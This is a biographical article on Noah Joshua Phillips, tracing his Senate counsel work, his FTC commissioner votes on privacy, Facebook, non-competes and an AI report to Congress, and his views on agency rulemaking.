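# Noah Joshua Phillips: Senate Counsel, FTC Commissioner and Antitrust Lawyer

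## Education, law practice and the Senate, 2000 to 2018

Noah Joshua Phillips is an American lawyer who specializes in antitrust, the law against mergers and business conduct that harm competition. He has worked on antitrust in private practice, as a legal adviser to Senator John Cornyn of Texas from 2011 to 2018, and as a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2018 to 2022. He now co-chairs the antitrust practice at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. The firm's profile of him, *Noah Joshua Phillips*, lists artificial intelligence and data privacy among the subjects on which he advises clients.

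### What the FTC does

The FTC dates from 1914 and has two missions, protecting competition and protecting consumers. It shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice but is the only federal agency with both missions across broad sectors of the economy. Five commissioners run it on seven-year terms, with at most three from one party, and the president picks one of them as chair. The commissioners vote on whether to sue, settle or issue a rule, and a commissioner who is outvoted can do little more than publish a dissenting statement explaining why they voted no. When Phillips served, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The Supreme Court ended that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

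Much of the agency's work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" (the antitrust half) and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (the consumer half). Under the consumer tests in the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test mentions data or software, so when a company mishandles personal information, FTC lawyers who rely on Section 5 have to argue from these general words.

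The commissioners can act against a single company by issuing a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that it has broken the law. If the company fights the complaint, an administrative law judge inside the agency holds a trial and gives a first decision. Either side may appeal that decision to the commissioners, and the company may then go to a federal court of appeals. If the company settles, it accepts the agency's terms in a consent order without admitting liability, and the public normally has thirty days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. A company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, but a first breach of Section 5 generally carries none. That gap came up at Phillips's confirmation hearing.

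The FTC can also write rules for a whole industry. Since 1975, it has had to use the Magnuson-Moss procedure in Section 18 of the FTC Act for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", define it specifically, and offer informal hearings where interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine. A company that knowingly breaks the finished rule faces a civil penalty the first time. Because a rule governs the future conduct of every company it covers, it is much closer to legislation than a lawsuit over one company's past conduct, which matters for Phillips's later objections to FTC rulemaking.

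### Banking and litigation

Phillips graduated from Dartmouth College in 2000 and became an analyst at Wasserstein Perella & Co., an investment bank in New York. He then studied law at Stanford, where he won the law school's moot court competition and graduated in 2005. After clerking for Judge Edward Prado of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, he joined Cravath's litigation department in 2006. He left in 2010 for Steptoe & Johnson in Washington, and in 2011 he was working for Senator John Cornyn.

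There is little public record of these years. In his *Statement of Noah Joshua Phillips* (2018) to the Senate, Phillips said he had worked as a mergers and acquisitions analyst, then as a lawyer on antitrust litigation, fraud litigation and merger review. His employers' biographies are no more specific and name no client or case. He had at least seen mergers from the bankers' side as well as the lawyers' before he entered government. Nothing on record from this period connects him with data or technology policy.

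### Counsel to Senator Cornyn

Phillips started in Cornyn's office as counsel and later became chief counsel, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Noah Joshua Phillips*. *Senate questions FTC nominees on harms, robocalls and breach notification*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says he was chief counsel for almost a decade. But by his own count, he had spent a little over six years in the Senate altogether.

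Cornyn sat on the Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust, intellectual property and the federal courts, and votes on judicial nominees before the full Senate does. Each senator on the committee has their own lawyers, led by a chief counsel. The chief counsel reads bills, drafts amendments, prepares the senator for hearings, meets the companies and groups that a bill would affect, and negotiates with other senators' lawyers. Phillips told the Commerce Committee that "legislation is hard" and requires judgment, an understanding of complex problems and the ability to find common ground between the parties. For part of this time, Cornyn was also the Republican whip, the senator who rounds up the party's votes, so his counsel probably handled a wider range of issues.

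Phillips advised Cornyn on antitrust, constitutional law, consumer privacy, fraud and intellectual property, according to the notice the FTC (2018) issued when he took office. The White House biography in ProPublica's *Noah Joshua Phillips* lists the same five subjects in the same order. Both lists most likely come from one text, so their agreement is weak corroboration. Cravath's profile adds judicial nominations. The firm's 2022 announcement of his hiring has the longest list, which also includes administrative law, bankruptcy and securities.

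Of the items listed, consumer privacy matters most for his later work on technology, because it is his earliest documented link to data policy. But these biographies mention it only in a list, and none ties Phillips to a particular bill, on privacy or anything else. The advice that staff give a senator rarely becomes public. It is safest to conclude only that he spent several years around privacy as a question for legislators, in an office that normally responded to a gap in the law by drafting a statute.

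### Nomination and hearing

President Trump announced in October 2017 that he intended to nominate Phillips, and sent the nomination to the Senate on 25 January 2018. Trump's *Five Nominations Sent to the Senate Today* (2018) lists Phillips for a seven-year term from 26 September 2016, in the seat of Julie Brill, whose term had expired. More than a year and a half of the new term would be gone by the time he started. The FTC had been operating with only one commissioner from each party since early 2017, according to Inside Privacy's *President Trump Nominates Four New Commissioners to FTC* (2018). Two of the other nominees, Joseph Simons and Christine Wilson, had held senior posts at the agency before. Phillips came from outside it, as did Rohit Chopra, a Democrat and former official of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

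The four nominees appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 14 February. Cornyn, Phillips's employer, introduced him as an expert in intellectual property, antitrust and technical issues with a gift for building bipartisan consensus. WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission Update* (2018), a law firm's detailed summary of the hearing, describes a positive tone and no opposition to any nominee. IAPP's reporter called the hearing largely ceremonial, because the senators had already met the nominees in private, and complained that the nominees mostly dodged the questions. Phillips's testimony is a better guide to his starting assumptions than to what he would do.

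Phillips expressed those assumptions most fully in his opening statement. He said that nothing in history has done more for social progress than the free market, but he thought that markets do better when they have "rules of the road" and cops who enforce them, and he counted the FTC among these cops. He read out the agency's mission statement, including its closing promise to avoid "unduly burdening legitimate business activity", and said that he believed in it. He said the agency must faithfully execute the authority Congress has given it, be predictable and intellectually rigorous, with sound rules that consumers and businesses can rely on, and keep up with developments in technology and business at a time when Americans were "sharing their data for use in new and different ways".

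The image of the cop fits the rest of the statement. A police officer enforces rules that somebody else wrote, and Phillips made clear that he saw Congress as the author of those rules. He said that working in the Senate had given him a personal appreciation for "the primacy of Congress in fashioning national policy", and added, "I know what goes into the words you write." The passage proves little by itself, because a nominee has reason to flatter the senators who will vote on him. But it is consistent with his career up to then, and he returned to the idea in writing after the hearing.

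Phillips's promise to keep abreast of technology was much looser than his promise about Congress, because he did not say what the agency should do with what it learned. He also did not say what should happen when a new use of data harms people in a way that existing statutes do not clearly cover. A commissioner who puts technology first might stretch Section 5 to cover the harm or write a rule, while one who puts Congress first might describe the problem and ask for a new law. Phillips listed Congress first and technology last, which suggests he leaned toward the second approach, though this is an inference.

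His answers to senators' questions lean the same way. When Senator Tom Udall raised the collection of children's data, Chopra said the issue warranted very specific attention, while Phillips called consumer education a crucial tool for telling parents about the risks. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the commissioners to press for competition among airlines even where the FTC lacks jurisdiction. Phillips offered to make the FTC a resource for other agencies that wanted its expertise, and Blumenthal replied that he would rather see it "be a champion". Phillips spoke about technology companies only in general terms, saying that they have a large impact on people's lives and that the FTC has a role in ensuring competition.

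Data breaches took up a good part of the session because the credit reporting company Equifax had disclosed a huge one in 2017. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether five weeks was too long for a company to wait before telling the public. Chopra said that several weeks generally did not sound fast enough. According to WilmerHale's summary, Phillips said that breach notification raised serious issues that he looked forward to working on. He agreed with Simons that data breaches were the agency's biggest challenge in consumer protection, but warned that they should not distract it from looking out for children, veterans, the elderly and Americans generally, which IAPP quotes him as calling the agency's "bread and butter".

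The two accounts differ on one point. IAPP reports that all the nominees, in an exchange about a data-breach bill of Blumenthal's, agreed that the FTC should get the authority to impose civil penalties. WilmerHale reports only that each nominee expressed concern about whether the agency had enough authority to give companies an incentive to protect data. If IAPP is right, Phillips was open from the start to a stronger FTC in this field, provided that its new powers came from a statute, which would be consistent with everything else he said about Congress.

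### Written answers on algorithms

Senators could send further questions until 20 February, and answers were due by the 26th. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the Federal Trade Commission*, is 145 pages long and was published in 2020. In his answers to three Republican senators, Phillips made what seem to be his earliest public remarks on algorithms.

Senator Roger Wicker asked Phillips whether people should be able to see how the algorithms behind targeted advertising single them out. In his *Response to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable Roger F. Wicker*, Phillips wrote that reaching likely buyers may help both the buyers and the advertisers. He acknowledged that consumers are "rightly interested in the means by which they are reached" and said he would be willing to explore the question with colleagues and staff. Wicker also asked about outside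 audits to check that algorithms do what companies claim and do not harm competition or consumer choice. Phillips replied that the FTC needed to monitor the growing use of algorithms closely, and that he would be interested in whether such audits were a reasonable way to protect consumers and promote competition.

Phillips neither endorsed nor rejected transparency rules or audits. Wicker had not mentioned prices, but Phillips named "determining pricing" as a use of algorithms to watch. This is a typical concern for an antitrust lawyer, because software that sets prices for competing sellers might help them keep prices high together.

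Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether the four largest technology companies, which he valued at $2.8 trillion, were simply too big. Phillips wrote that size is not in itself a concern under the antitrust laws, because it may reflect success in giving consumers products they value, "improving their welfare". A company breaks the law when it gains or keeps market power through anticompetitive conduct. He added that no corporation, however large, is above the law. His reasoning follows the consumer welfare standard, though he did not name it. This is the view that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on consumers, through price, output, quality and innovation.

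Answering a question from Senator Dean Heller about contact lens prescriptions, Phillips wrote that the Constitution gives Congress the task of writing the laws and "the Executive Branch – including the FTC" the task of enforcing them. He thought the agency should carry out what Congress intended, as reflected in the text of the laws it passed. He said he had not studied the contact lens rule in depth and took no position on changing it.

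### Confirmation

The Senate confirmed Phillips on 26 April 2018, together with the other four nominees, Simons, Wilson, Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. Bartz (2018), in *Senate confirms first Trump picks for Federal Trade Commission*, reported for Reuters that the voice vote was unanimous. A voice vote does not record how each senator voted, and this one covered three Republicans and two Democrats together, so it is weak evidence of what the Senate thought of Phillips in particular. Senator John Thune, who chaired the Commerce Committee, welcomed the commission's return to full strength in the committee's *Thune on Confirmation of Federal Trade Commissioners* and named robocalls, privacy and data security as the challenges ahead.

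Phillips took the oath on 2 May 2018, according to Stanford Law School, although his official FTC biography counts his service from the day of the vote. Chopra and Slaughter joined the same day. Slaughter had held nearly the same job for the Democrats, as chief counsel to their Senate leader, Charles Schumer. Trump's dismissal of her in 2025 led to the Supreme Court's ruling on the removal of commissioners.

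## In the majority at the FTC, 2018 to January 2021

By 2018, many of the matters on which every FTC commissioner had to vote concerned data, so Phillips did not need to seek out technology policy. The agency had brought more than 100 privacy and data security cases in twenty years and was already investigating Equifax and Facebook when he arrived. It also held public hearings on whether new technology called for new enforcement policies, including two days on algorithms and AI in November 2018.

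Republicans held three of the five seats until January 2021, so Phillips usually won when the commissioners split by party. But the Republican chairman, Joseph Simons, supported two technology cases that Phillips voted against, 1-800 Contacts and the antitrust suit against Facebook.

### Testimony on privacy law

All five commissioners appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 27 November 2018. Several senators were drafting a national privacy law after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The official record of the hearing is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024).

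Phillips supported a privacy law, as did every other commissioner, but he wanted Congress to decide what the law was for before it chose the tools. He called privacy "a nebulous concept" and urged senators to be frank about "the wrongs you seek to right". He cited government data suggesting that Americans worry much more about identity theft and fraud than about companies collecting their data. He thought Congress should itself make the value judgments that a privacy law involves, and said that "broad delegations to an expert agency are a poor substitute" for lawmaking.

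Simons and the other Republican, Christine Wilson, wanted the FTC to have the power to fine companies for privacy violations, and so did the Democrat Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. Phillips said he had "a slightly different view", though not a settled one. He worried that a company facing large fines under a vague law might drop useful products along with harmful ones, so he thought Congress should define the harm and the penalty together.

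Slaughter responded to this kind of caution by saying that the FTC could not seek penalties for most misuse of consumer data, however egregious. She also wanted the agency to write privacy rules, because it can usually update a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute. Phillips saw that flexibility as a drawback. In written answers after the hearing, he said that rule changes can be "terrifically difficult" for businesses trying to adapt.

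Phillips was much more willing to expand the FTC's powers on data security. He called a data security law his "number one priority" and supported fines for a first violation. He reasoned that victims of identity theft often cannot tell which company lost their data, so that company does not pay for the damage and has too little reason to spend money on security. A well-judged fine would correct this. He was also willing to let the FTC write rules to implement a data security statute, provided that Congress had made the difficult choices. These positions resolve some of the conflict between accounts of his confirmation hearing, because they show that he did favor new penalties, at least for poor data security.

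Phillips's request that Congress let the FTC go back to ordering "reasonable" data security is hard to reconcile with his concern about vague law. In June 2018, a federal appeals court had thrown out the agency's data security order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order was not specific enough. Phillips sensibly argued that companies need room to match their precautions to their own risks. But a company that can be fined for unreasonable security faces some of the same uncertainty he warned about in privacy law.

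Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the FTC would investigate how "black-box A.I. systems" work and the biases that shape them. The agency can order companies to provide information for a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even when it does not suspect a violation. Phillips agreed that algorithms and AI were important to study, and said he understood that the agency planned some technology studies but had not chosen the subjects. When Senator John Thune suggested a study of data collection by Google, Facebook, Amazon and others, Phillips warned against making it too broad. He recalled an earlier FTC program that required yearly financial data from hundreds of manufacturers and collapsed amid refusals and lawsuits. He also opposed turning the agency's technology research office into a full bureau, but did not explain why.

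### Privacy rules and competition

Phillips's most distinctive argument in 2018 was that a rule meant to protect consumers' privacy could leave them with fewer companies to choose from, which connected the FTC's work on consumer protection with its work on competition. He made the argument in a July speech, *Keep It: Maintaining Competition in the Privacy Debate*, and again to the senators in November, when he said that regulation can chill competition by "entrenching incumbents".

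The argument is based on the cost of compliance. A company needs lawyers, engineers and record-keeping to follow a privacy law, and much of that cost is the same whether it has ten thousand users or a billion. Facebook can easily afford it, while a startup may have to give up a product or never launch it. A law passed in response to the largest companies' misconduct could therefore protect them from new rivals.

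Phillips cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as evidence. He told the senators that early indications pointed to less investment in technology and greater concentration in advertising technology. The GDPR had been in force for only six months, so this was thin evidence for a lasting effect. Congress could also write a privacy law with lighter duties for small companies, and his argument would count less against it.

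The Democrat Rohit Chopra thought the trade-off was easier than Phillips suggested. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked about data minimization, the principle that a company should collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Chopra replied that a search engine's algorithm can keep improving without storing each person's search history. He expected American companies to follow the principle whatever Congress did, because much of the world was adopting it.

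In his written answer to Cortez Masto, Phillips called big data and AI areas of "tremendous and important innovation", but acknowledged that companies may use people's data in unexpected and unwelcome ways, and that keeping it for a long time creates a security risk. Elsewhere he proposed lighter treatment for data that nobody can trace back to a person. He did not discuss how reliably companies can make data anonymous, which matters a great deal for that proposal.

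### Representing the FTC abroad

Phillips spent much of his opening statement in November on international work. He asked Congress to renew the SAFE WEB Act and remove its expiry date. The act lets the FTC share evidence with foreign authorities and help their investigations. The agency had used it to work with Canada on its first children's privacy case about internet-connected toys. Congress renewed the act in 2020, but only until 2027.

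He also defended Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let companies transfer personal data from the European Union to the United States if they promised to protect it. The FTC enforced those promises. Phillips said the agency looked for violations in every privacy investigation, monitored participants on its own initiative and had brought nearly 50 actions under this and related programs. The EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, mainly because of American government surveillance, which the FTC does not control.

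According to his biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, Phillips represented the FTC at the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, at G7 meetings and on the competition committee of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The privacy conference's website lists him as a participant in 2018 but doesn't list a session for him. The Federalist Society notes that it usually gets biographies from their subjects, so these sources are better evidence of his role than of his influence.

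### His antitrust opinions on appeal

The same biography, which follows the wording of Cravath's, claims that federal appeals courts "consistently upheld" his written antitrust opinions. Two cases test this.

The first, Impax, concerned a generic version of the painkiller Opana ER. Endo, which made the original, had sued Impax for patent infringement, and the companies settled in 2010. Impax agreed to wait until January 2013 to sell its generic. In return, Endo promised not to launch a competing generic during Impax's first six months on the market, and to pay Impax if sales of the original fell sharply before Impax's launch. FTC staff argued that Endo was paying a rival to stay out of the market. The agency's administrative law judge dismissed the case, finding that the settlement did more good than harm because it protected Impax against Endo's later patents.

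The commissioners reversed him unanimously in March 2019, and Phillips wrote their opinion. He found that Impax had not shown that the payment was necessary for any of those benefits. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the decision in April 2021. It agreed that the companies could have settled without a payment, which would have restricted competition less.

Phillips wrote a dissent in 1-800 Contacts. The company, which sells contact lenses online, had sued rivals whose ads appeared when people searched for its name. Most of the rivals settled, with each side agreeing not to buy search ads tied to the other's name. In November 2018, Simons wrote the majority decision, which held that these agreements were illegal because they kept shoppers from seeing cheaper offers. The majority treated the agreements as "inherently suspect", which allowed the agency to presume harm without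 fully studying the market. Phillips objected that settlements of trademark disputes have a plausible legitimate purpose, protecting a brand name, and that the agency should have fully weighed their harms and benefits.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out the decision in June 2021 and ordered the FTC to dismiss the case. The court rejected the shortcut, as Phillips had, and also found that the agency had not shown a workable, less restrictive way to protect the trademarks.

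The court was reviewing the majority's decision, so it did not strictly uphold Phillips's opinion, but it reached his result for much the same reason. The firm's claim is fair in substance, although "consistently" is a strong word for one affirmed opinion and one successful dissent.

### The $5 billion Facebook settlement

The FTC announced its privacy settlement with Facebook on 24 July 2019. Phillips, Simons and Wilson voted for it, and Chopra and Slaughter voted against. The agency alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 consent order by misleading users about their control over their personal data. Apps could collect information about a user's friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. The complaint also covered facial recognition, which Facebook had turned on by default for tens of millions of people, although its data policy suggested they would have to opt in.

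Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and accepted a new twenty-year order. Its board had to set up an independent privacy committee, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter, with personal penalties for a false certification. The company also had to review the privacy risks of every new product before launching it and get users' consent before using facial recognition in ways that went materially beyond what it had told them.

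Phillips argued in a joint statement with Simons and Wilson that the settlement secured more than a court was likely to award, without years of delay. Simons made the same case to reporters, according to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*, and called on Congress to pass a privacy law because the agency's authority was so limited.

The Democrats thought the agency should have fought Facebook in court instead of settling. Workplace Fairness' *FTC strikes $5B Facebook settlement against fierce Democratic objections* quotes Chopra's complaint that Zuckerberg and other executives got "blanket immunity for their role in the violations". Slaughter wanted to sue Facebook and Zuckerberg because she thought a public trial would be more likely to change the company. Both considered the fine too low, according to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses*.

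Nobody can know what a trial would have produced. The vote fits Phillips's testimony that fines work best for clearly defined violations, such as breaches of FTC orders. A federal court approved the settlement in 2020, but who controls it has since come into dispute. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for Facebook's parent company, Meta, told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement.

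### Non-compete clauses and the power to make rules

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or starting a rival for some time after leaving a job. After the 2018 hearing, Blumenthal asked whether the FTC should write a rule on these clauses, and Phillips answered that it was "probably premature". By January 2020, when the agency held a workshop on them, he had a more fundamental objection.

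In *Non-Compete Clauses in the Workplace*, Phillips (2020) said that workers gain bargaining power when they can leave, and he was troubled that non-competes covered about 12% of workers earning less than $40,000 a year. He also saw benefits, since the clauses can protect trade secrets and encourage employers to train their staff. But his main question was whether the FTC had the power to act by issuing a rule.

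The agency had issued only one competition rule, a 1960s rule on men's and boys' clothing that applied a specific statutory ban on price discrimination and related practices. The FTC never enforced it and withdrew it in the 1990s. A non-compete rule would have to rest entirely on the ban on "unfair methods of competition" in Section 5.

Phillips thought that might violate the Constitution. Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it hands over power to make policy. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president approve "codes of fair competition", wording very close to Section 5. The justices said the FTC was different because it decided what was unfair case by case, after a complaint, a hearing and findings based on evidence. Phillips pointed out that the agency would lose this defense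 if it wrote a general rule. He added that states had traditionally governed non-competes, and that neither the FTC nor any court had found one to be an unfair method of competition.

He presented all this as a concern he wanted to hear more about, not as a final view. Fox Business' *FTC may crack down on non-compete agreements* described his objection as a lack of evidence that the clauses do harm, which leaves out most of his argument. Slaughter took the opposite view, saying that the FTC "need not wait for legislation".

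### The antitrust suit against Facebook

On 9 December 2020, the FTC voted 3–2 to sue Facebook for illegally maintaining a monopoly in social networking. Phillips and Wilson voted no, so Simons must have joined the two Democrats in voting yes. The agency alleged that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove threats, and had limited rivals' access to code for connecting to its platforms. It asked the court to make Facebook undo both purchases, as Axios' *FTC and states sue Facebook for illegally stifling competition* (2020) reported.

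The FTC's case page records Phillips's vote but no reason for it. One possible reason appears in his written answers from the 2018 hearing, where he said that once merged companies have combined their operations, it can be very hard or even impossible to "unscramble the eggs". The FTC had let both purchases go ahead when Facebook made them. This is a guess, and he may equally have doubted the agency's evidence of a monopoly.

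In November 2025, after a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly, and the FTC appealed. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). That supports its argument that it competes with video apps such as TikTok. In October 2026, the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

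The ruling favors the commissioners who voted no, but it does not prove they were right in 2020. Boasberg asked whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, and the market had changed a good deal in five years.

### Everalbum

Phillips's vote most clearly linked to AI in these years was in a small case about Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC announced a settlement with its developer, Everalbum, on 11 January 2021, after a 5–0 vote. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the complaint, it was on by default for most of them, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its own facial recognition technology, which it used in services for business customers. It had promised to delete the photos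 of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the facial data it had taken from users without their express consent. It also had to delete any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. This matters for AI companies because a company that deleted only the photos could keep making money from the model it had trained on them. Everalbum paid no fine, so losing the models probably cost it more than any other part of the settlement.

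Phillips published no separate reasons, but Chopra issued a statement that went well beyond the case and called facial recognition "fundamentally flawed", according to National Law Review's *Everalbum Settles with FTC over Facial Recognition Technology in its Ever App* (2021). He also welcomed the order to delete the models as a correction, because the FTC had let earlier violators keep technology built on improperly obtained data.

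The complaint was based on broken promises, which are ordinary deception under Section 5, so the agency needed no new rule or statute to bring it. A commissioner could vote yes without sharing Chopra's view of facial recognition. In May 2021, after Simons had left, the four remaining commissioners, including Phillips, voted unanimously to make the order final.

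## In the minority at the FTC, 2021 to 2022

Democrats took over leadership of the FTC in January 2021, when Joe Biden became president and Simons resigned. Lina Khan joined the agency on 15 June and became its chair, leaving the two Republicans, Phillips and Christine Wilson, in the minority. The Democrats lost their third vote when Rohit Chopra left in October 2021, and the four remaining commissioners could split evenly until Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy lawyer from Georgetown, took the fifth seat in May 2022. The two votes most relevant here, on AI and on data collection, both came in the five months between Bedoya's arrival and Phillips's departure.

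The first disputes were about the extent of the agency's powers. In July 2021, the new majority withdrew a 2015 policy statement that had tied the antitrust half of Section 5 to the consumer welfare standard. According to *A Tribute to FTC Commissioner Noah Phillips*, an admiring essay from the technology policy think tank ITIF, Phillips objected that this left the agency with "unchecked regulatory authority", and that the public had a week's notice and could speak only after the vote. The same month, the agency simplified its procedure for writing rules under Section 18 and allowed the chair to preside over the hearings.

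Phillips sometimes voted with the Democrats. He told an interviewer in March 2022 that there was "quite a bit of continuity" in the cases the agency brought, and pointed to its unanimous challenge to the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm. He also joined the three Democrats in proposing a rule against unfair and deceptive practices by car dealers. Congress had given the FTC specific authority over them in 2010, so that vote is consistent with his objections to other rules.

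### What he thought the FTC could do about data

Phillips explained his position on data in three appearances in early 2022. The first was a conversation with Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer, whose old seat at the FTC he had filled. He told her that critics of targeted advertising had renamed it "surveillance" advertising without identifying any new conduct, according to AdExchanger's *FTC Commissioner Noah Phillips Addresses Surveillance Advertising*. He accepted that more kinds of businesses were using more data about people and that the resulting privacy problems would not go away, but said data collection and online advertising generated "literally trillions of dollars in economic activity".

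His legal argument began with the limits of Section 5. The FTC can ban only what is already illegal, so it has to show that a practice is unfair or deceptive. Phillips thought that was much harder for newer concerns, such as decisions made by algorithms, than for ordinary fraud. He called the test "a real check on our authority" and said that Congress had already defined "unfair". He was "not sold on creativity in law enforcement", and thought the FTC should choose the privacy problems it could prove and tell the public which ones it would leave alone.

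At a privacy conference in April, Phillips said that some of the worst harm came from small companies, and gave spyware, ransomware and stalking apps as examples. He was less clear about what should happen to algorithms built with improperly obtained data. He told Brill there was a "trend of rhetoric" in favor of making companies delete them. That sounds skeptical, but AdExchanger does not quote him rejecting the remedy, and he had voted for it in the Everalbum case a year earlier.

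In April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FTC's power to seek injunctions did not allow it to recover money. Phillips called the ruling very reasonable in *Antitrust Competition and its Intersection with Privacy Data Protection*, a Mercatus Center podcast with Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel. But he wanted Congress to restore the FTC's power to recover money, with payments based on consumers' losses rather than the company's gains. A payment based on gains can fall short of the victims' losses in a fraud, and can work as a penalty where the harm is small. Phillips thought it wrong to penalize companies under a standard as general as Section 5, which he compared to telling drivers to go at a "reasonable rate" without posting a speed limit.

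He predicted that the agency would start stretching its existing rules because it had few ways to get money, and said he had dissented from several attempts to do so. One was probably a September 2021 policy statement that applied an older rule on health records to data breaches by health apps.

### Why he wanted Congress to decide

Phillips distinguished between two kinds of rulemaking that reports of his views tend to confuse. He told Abbott flatly that he did not think the FTC had the authority to make competition rules. A federal appeals court had upheld such rules in the early 1970s, relying on a line in the part of the FTC Act about studying markets. Phillips said that for half a century nobody had read that line as a power to regulate, and that the Supreme Court now expected clear authorization from Congress before an agency settled questions of vast economic importance. He was particularly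 worried because Biden had called for competition rules on about seven subjects, including privacy, in a 2021 executive order. He repeated the constitutional objection he had raised about non-compete clauses, and added that competition rules would keep judges from examining each business practice on its facts.

Privacy rules would normally come under Section 18, where Congress did give the FTC power to define unfair and deceptive practices. Abbott also asked about Section 18, but Phillips answered only about competition. In these interviews, he objected to the FTC writing privacy rules because privacy involves "real trade-offs" and "Congress ought to make those big-value judgments", but he did not claim that the agency had no power to write them. A company that collects less data, for example, may expose its users to less risk but earn less from the advertising that pays for a free service.

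He did want a national privacy law, enforced by the FTC. States were passing privacy laws that conflicted with one another, even though data constantly crosses state borders. The conflicts were hardest on the small company "that would rather invest in engineers than lawyers". He said they also confused consumers, when much of their unease about privacy already came from not knowing what companies did with their data.

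Phillips also told Abbott why he opposed a separate technology bureau, a position he had not explained in 2018. He liked the idea of hiring more technologists but wanted them to work inside the antitrust, consumer protection and economics teams. He feared that a separate bureau would second-guess companies' products, offering opinions on how a company "could have designed that better".

Phillips's view that Congress should decide on privacy rules was reasonable, but he had no real answer for what to do if it never did. Congress had been trying to pass a general privacy law for more than a decade. Until it succeeded, his approach meant that the FTC would go on suing companies one at a time, usually without being able to fine them for a first violation.

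### The report on AI and online harms

In the 2021 appropriations act, Congress asked the FTC to study how AI might identify or remove harmful material online, from scams, fake reviews and illegal drug sales to hate crimes, sexual exploitation and election misinformation. Congress also asked the agency to recommend laws that could advance such uses of AI, and gave it a year to do the work.

The commissioners voted 4–1 on 16 June 2022 to send Congress a report that urged "great caution" about relying on AI for any of this. It warned that detection tools make mistakes because their training data is unrepresentative, they miss new kinds of harm and they do not understand context. They can also discriminate against groups of people or block lawful speech, and they need huge amounts of data, which gives companies a reason to collect more. The report suggested that lawmakers focus on keeping AI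 tools from causing more harm, since the large platforms were already using them, according to the FTC's announcement.

Phillips cast the only vote against the FTC's report to Congress on using AI against online harm. Wilson, the other Republican, voted for it and wrote a concurring statement. Phillips objected mainly that the agency had not done the study Congress ordered, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms* (2022) reported. He said that staff had produced "a kind of literature review" when they should have interviewed or surveyed the companies and people who use AI for this purpose. He also said the report cited the FTC's own work too often and lacked a serious comparison of costs and benefits.

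Phillips generally agreed with the report's main conclusion, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Cautions Against Use of AI to Combat Online Harms*. ITIF comes close to treating this vote as a defense of AI when it quotes his remark that the report "reads as a general indictment of the technology itself", but he thought AI had limits as a remedy for online harm and wanted better evidence about where it worked. That was a fair request, because a list of AI filters' failures does not show whether they do better or worse than human moderators, which legislators would need to know. The report also called the tools "largely rudimentary" five months before the release of ChatGPT, so its description of the technology dated quickly.

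### The commercial surveillance notice

On 11 August 2022, the FTC announced an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on "commercial surveillance" and data security. Agencies use an advance notice to seek public comment before drafting a rule. The FTC defined commercial surveillance as "the business of collecting, analyzing, and profiting from information about people", which covers most of the online economy. A resulting rule would have been the first wholly new one under Section 18 in decades, according to *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

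The notice's 95 questions covered harm to adults and children, the costs and benefits of regulation, and what rules the agency might write. Several were about automated decisions in areas such as housing, credit and employment. The agency asked how common algorithmic discrimination was, whether the agency had the authority to address it, and whether companies should have to take steps to prevent algorithmic errors. The agency counted workers as consumers, so the notice also covered software that employers use to monitor productivity.

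In *From Privacy to the Data Economy*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Angel infers from the questions what rules the agency had in mind. They included limits on some practices even where people had consented to them, outside audits, a duty to certify that automated systems met set standards, and orders to delete algorithms. Phillips did not oppose every tool on the list. He had expressed interest in audits of algorithms in 2018 and had voted for the deletion of algorithms in Everalbum.

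The FTC gave two main reasons for considering rules. A rule would allow fines for a first violation, and without them companies had too little incentive to comply before they were caught. The agency also lacked the staff to sue every offender.

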